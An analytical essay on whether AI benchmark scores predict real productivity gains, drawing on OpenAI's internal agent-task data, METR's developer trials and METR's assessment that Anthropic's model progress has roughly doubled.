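A benchmark can draw its tasks fairly from real jobs and still fail to predict how much AI helps the people who do those jobs. METR (2026) suggests that agents may do well on "textbook" or "toy" research problems without being able to improve the heavily optimised algorithms that leading laboratories use. Testing whether scores predict how useful AI is in real work requires evidence from outside the benchmark. A company can examine the tasks its staff already give to agents, researchers can run experiments on people using AI, and an outsider can measure whether a laboratory that relies on agents makes faster progress.

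### Delegated tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how its researchers used coding agents, and a second report with the same title updated the figures in November. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of tokens a day, and the research organisation's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour.

For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

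These are real tasks, but OpenAI has to estimate both their length and their outcome. According to the September report, task length was an estimate of how long a person would need, and an AI agent classified each session as a success or a failure. OpenAI excluded sessions with an uncertain outcome, which can skew the reported success rate. If agents clearly succeed at 40 of 100 tasks and clearly fail at 40, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, depending on the other 20. The classifier can also make the same mistakes as any other model grader.

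Success "without human intervention" is a high standard. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report involved at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, a 35% unaided success rate would imply a total success rate above 70%, including tasks where researchers intervened.

OpenAI estimated that agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the weak area as core software engineering. Benchmarks concentrate on programming, so someone who had looked only at them would probably have expected agents to be better at the coding. Success on public software projects may be a poor guide to performance on a laboratory's serving code, because that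 code is private, specialised and already highly optimised.

Unlike a score on a benchmark with fixed tasks, the average also depends on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. If half of the tasks were monitoring and half were inference coding, the rates above would give an average of (79 + 25) ÷ 2 = 52%. If researchers then raised the share of monitoring to 80%, the average would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI reports that agents did much more monitoring between January and August, which could raise the average because they are good at it. But researchers also gave them longer and higher-level tasks, which could lower it. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for these changes.

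### Naam's comparison with time horizons

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist and author Ramez Naam (2026) argues that company records contradict forecasts based on METR's time horizons. He uses OpenAI's data and similar data from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon to compare the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside each company with the length that benchmarks would predict.

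METR has not measured every model, so Naam estimates the time horizon that usually goes with a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combination of many benchmarks. For the models used inside the companies, the predicted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the leading model on 1 September, the estimate is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

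A 12-minute horizon at 80% success is compatible with agents finishing 46% of tasks that last two to four hours, because 80% is a much higher standard. We can check this by fitting METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's two success rates, treating the tasks in the two groups as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoints).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished without help, 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
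| Finished without help, 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizons are rough estimates, because they lie far below the shortest tasks in the calculation and two points are too few to test the curve. But October's horizon of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply. The fit may also explain his finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than forecasts predicted. Agents became much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones. At 50% success, the implied horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast.

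### Three objections to the comparison

Naam responds to three criticisms, which have different effects on his argument.

One criticism is that ECI may not be the right basis for estimating a time horizon. METR's results support this. In November it reported *50%* horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, so their 80% horizons must be considerably shorter than the 26.7 hours in Naam's comparison. With the range of slopes discussed earlier, an 80% horizon would be between 2.7 and 6.75 hours. That is roughly 10 to 34 times the internal figure of 12 to 16 minutes, which is still a large gap but much smaller than 133-fold.

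Anthropic may also be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case those two companies' records would be poor evidence of what the best AI can do. This would weaken the comparison with the leading model of 1 September, but it would matter less for the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's results with the predicted horizon of its own models. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing data as detailed as OpenAI's.

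The last criticism is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in another team's system, or to find an effect that does not exist. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. Even a few can greatly reduce an 80% horizon. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours on feasible tasks, with a slope of 1.

| Share of tasks that are impossible | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
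|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 hours | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| 10% | 8 hours | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 15% | 7 hours | 38 minutes |
| 20% | 6 hours | none |

If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent cannot succeed on more than 80% of them. Impossible tasks affect comparisons at 50% success much less, and at that level METR's 27 hours is about twelve times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's records.

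### Are the two measures comparable?

The hours in METR's and OpenAI's figures are not directly comparable. METR's tasks have complete instructions and mostly automatic scoring, while the requests behind OpenAI's figure come from researchers and may be vague, and a classifier determines whether the result was good enough. METR counts any success by an agent working alone, but OpenAI's figure excludes successes in which a researcher stepped in, even if the agent would have recovered without help.

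The human times may also reflect different levels of familiarity with the task. METR times people who are new to the task, whereas an estimate for OpenAI's work may assume someone who knows the code. If a newcomer needs eight hours for a job that an insider does in two, the same agent's horizon will appear four times as long on METR's scale. That difference alone would reduce the twelvefold gap to threefold.

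Naam is right that time horizons are a poor guide to what agents finish unaided inside a company. But his ratios do not measure how wrong METR's results are, because they compare results from different tasks done under different rules. A better test would be to take a random sample of delegated tasks, time other employees doing them, and run several models on them from the same starting point.

### Experiments on developers

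Researchers can't tell from records of delegated work how long the same people would have taken without AI, but they can estimate this with an experiment that randomly assigns when people use AI.

METR's first trial, in early 2025, followed 16 experienced open-source developers through 246 tasks on their own projects. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Developers have long since replaced the tools tested, but the result was a useful warning because models of the time already scored well on programming benchmarks and still slowed down people who knew their projects.

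METR began a larger study in August 2025, with 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February (METR, 2026).

| Group | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

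Both newer intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and more developers now refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

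A few missing tasks like that can hide most of the effect. A developer might have nine tasks that each take two hours without AI and 1.9 hours with it, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without it and two with it. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 19.1, or by about half. If the developer withholds the long task, the study would measure a saving of only 5%.

Other problems made the measurements harder to interpret. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they could not easily say how long a task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimate, but the study cannot show how much larger.

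People also choose different work when they have AI. METR distinguishes AI's effect on the tasks people used to do, on the tasks they do now, and on the value of their work. Suppose AI lets a researcher build a chart in two hours instead of 20, a tenfold speed-up on the new task. If the researcher would have given up only three hours of ordinary work to have the chart, the value of their work in those two hours rises by a factor of only 1.5. In a METR survey, 349 technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, though METR gives reasons to doubt numbers this large.

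### Comparing models with people in the loop

Giving everyone an AI model and varying which one they use avoids the need to recruit people who will work without AI. In November 2026, METR tried this in a pilot. It randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People using Fable 5 reached the eight-hour result of the Opus 4.6 group after about 4.4 hours, which is a speed-up of

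8 ÷ 4.4 ≈ 1.8

Because METR set the task, participants could not hold back tasks they expected AI to do quickly. The method also measures how much a newer model adds, which is what matters to an employer who already uses AI. It does not measure the speed-up over working without AI, which would be larger if Opus 4.6 also helps.

The 1.8-fold speed-up is much smaller than some differences between the models' benchmark scores. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects, nearly four times as many as Opus 4.6, which completed 4.2%. There is no reason to expect the two ratios to match, because the index counts projects that a model finishes alone, while a person in METR's pilot could help the weaker model when it got stuck. The speed-up also may not apply to the rest of a researcher's job, because it comes from one pilot on one task, making a script run faster, and recent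 models are strongest at tasks like this that have a number to improve.

A study of ordinary software work found a much smaller effect. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5, and most of its users in Claude Code went back to Opus 4.8 for about two and a half weeks. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarises a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard that uses the interruption as a natural experiment. It found that developers' merge rates barely changed. Five other model upgrades in 2026 also produced no reliable increase in merged work, whereas starting to use a coding agent at all had a much larger effect.

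This evidence is observational, and two and a half weeks is a short time to detect a change. Opus 4.8 was also newer than the Opus 4.6 in METR's pilot, so users lost less when they switched. But the result makes sense if review limits how much code a project can merge. A model that writes code in half the time cannot double a team's output if maintainers still need as long to read it. Better models may also have improved the code or let developers attempt harder changes, but a count of merged changes would not measure either effect.

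### Measuring a laboratory's progress

A large speed-up on one task may have little effect on a laboratory if something else is the bottleneck, so METR tried to measure the combined effect at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

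METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of ECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

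That interval does not cover all the uncertainty. Across other reasonable ways of analysing the scores, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The result also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that public models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. Adding recent internal models makes a lasting acceleration more plausible.

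Faster progress need not be due to AI. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that growth in training compute does not explain it. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would now be about 1.2 times what it was before.

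Readers cannot check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR quotes the company as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, but Anthropic also has an interest in how people see its progress. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

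Small differences in the estimate matter because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning threshold. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version of its report and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

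### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling a laboratory's progress requires making its researchers far more than twice as fast. Cotra did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The argument begins with the two sources of progress, better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute half. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, total progress can double only if algorithms improve three times as fast:

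0.5 (compute) + 3 × 0.5 (algorithms) = 2

If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to roughly ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

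The agreement between ten and 12 offers limited reassurance, because METR's trials have shown that self-reports can be quite unreliable. A tenfold speed-up would also require AI to speed up nearly all of a researcher's work. If a fifth of the old workload took as long as before, the whole job could be at most five times as fast, even if AI did the rest instantly. High-level planning may be one of the slower parts, since it was still a minimal fraction of agents' output at OpenAI in August. But Anthropic may be different, or AI may help researchers plan without writing much. The estimate of ten may also be too high because it assumes that the doubling is real, that AI caused most of it and that labour and compute matter equally.

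### What the assessment can say about a benchmark

The main published measure of Anthropic's acceleration, AECI, is made from benchmark scores. It therefore cannot independently confirm that high scores on AI research benchmarks translate into faster research, although the acceleration is sometimes taken as confirmation of this. AECI would also have risen faster if Anthropic had only become better at training models for benchmarks. Lorica makes the related point that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers and may not apply to more complex work. The interviews and internal data could provide a more independent check, but outsiders can see too little of them.

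An independent measurement of the acceleration also could not show which benchmarks are good. Scores on the NanoGPT speedrun, METR's software tasks and the Remote Labor Index all rose during the same year, so a doubling of Anthropic's progress is equally consistent with each of them. It would also be consistent with a benchmark of chess problems, if models had happened to improve at chess. To validate a benchmark, an evaluator would need to compare several models or laboratories and find that those with higher scores also gained more in their actual research, after allowing for differences in staff and compute. METR's assessment doesn't allow this comparison because it covers one laboratory and produces one overall factor.
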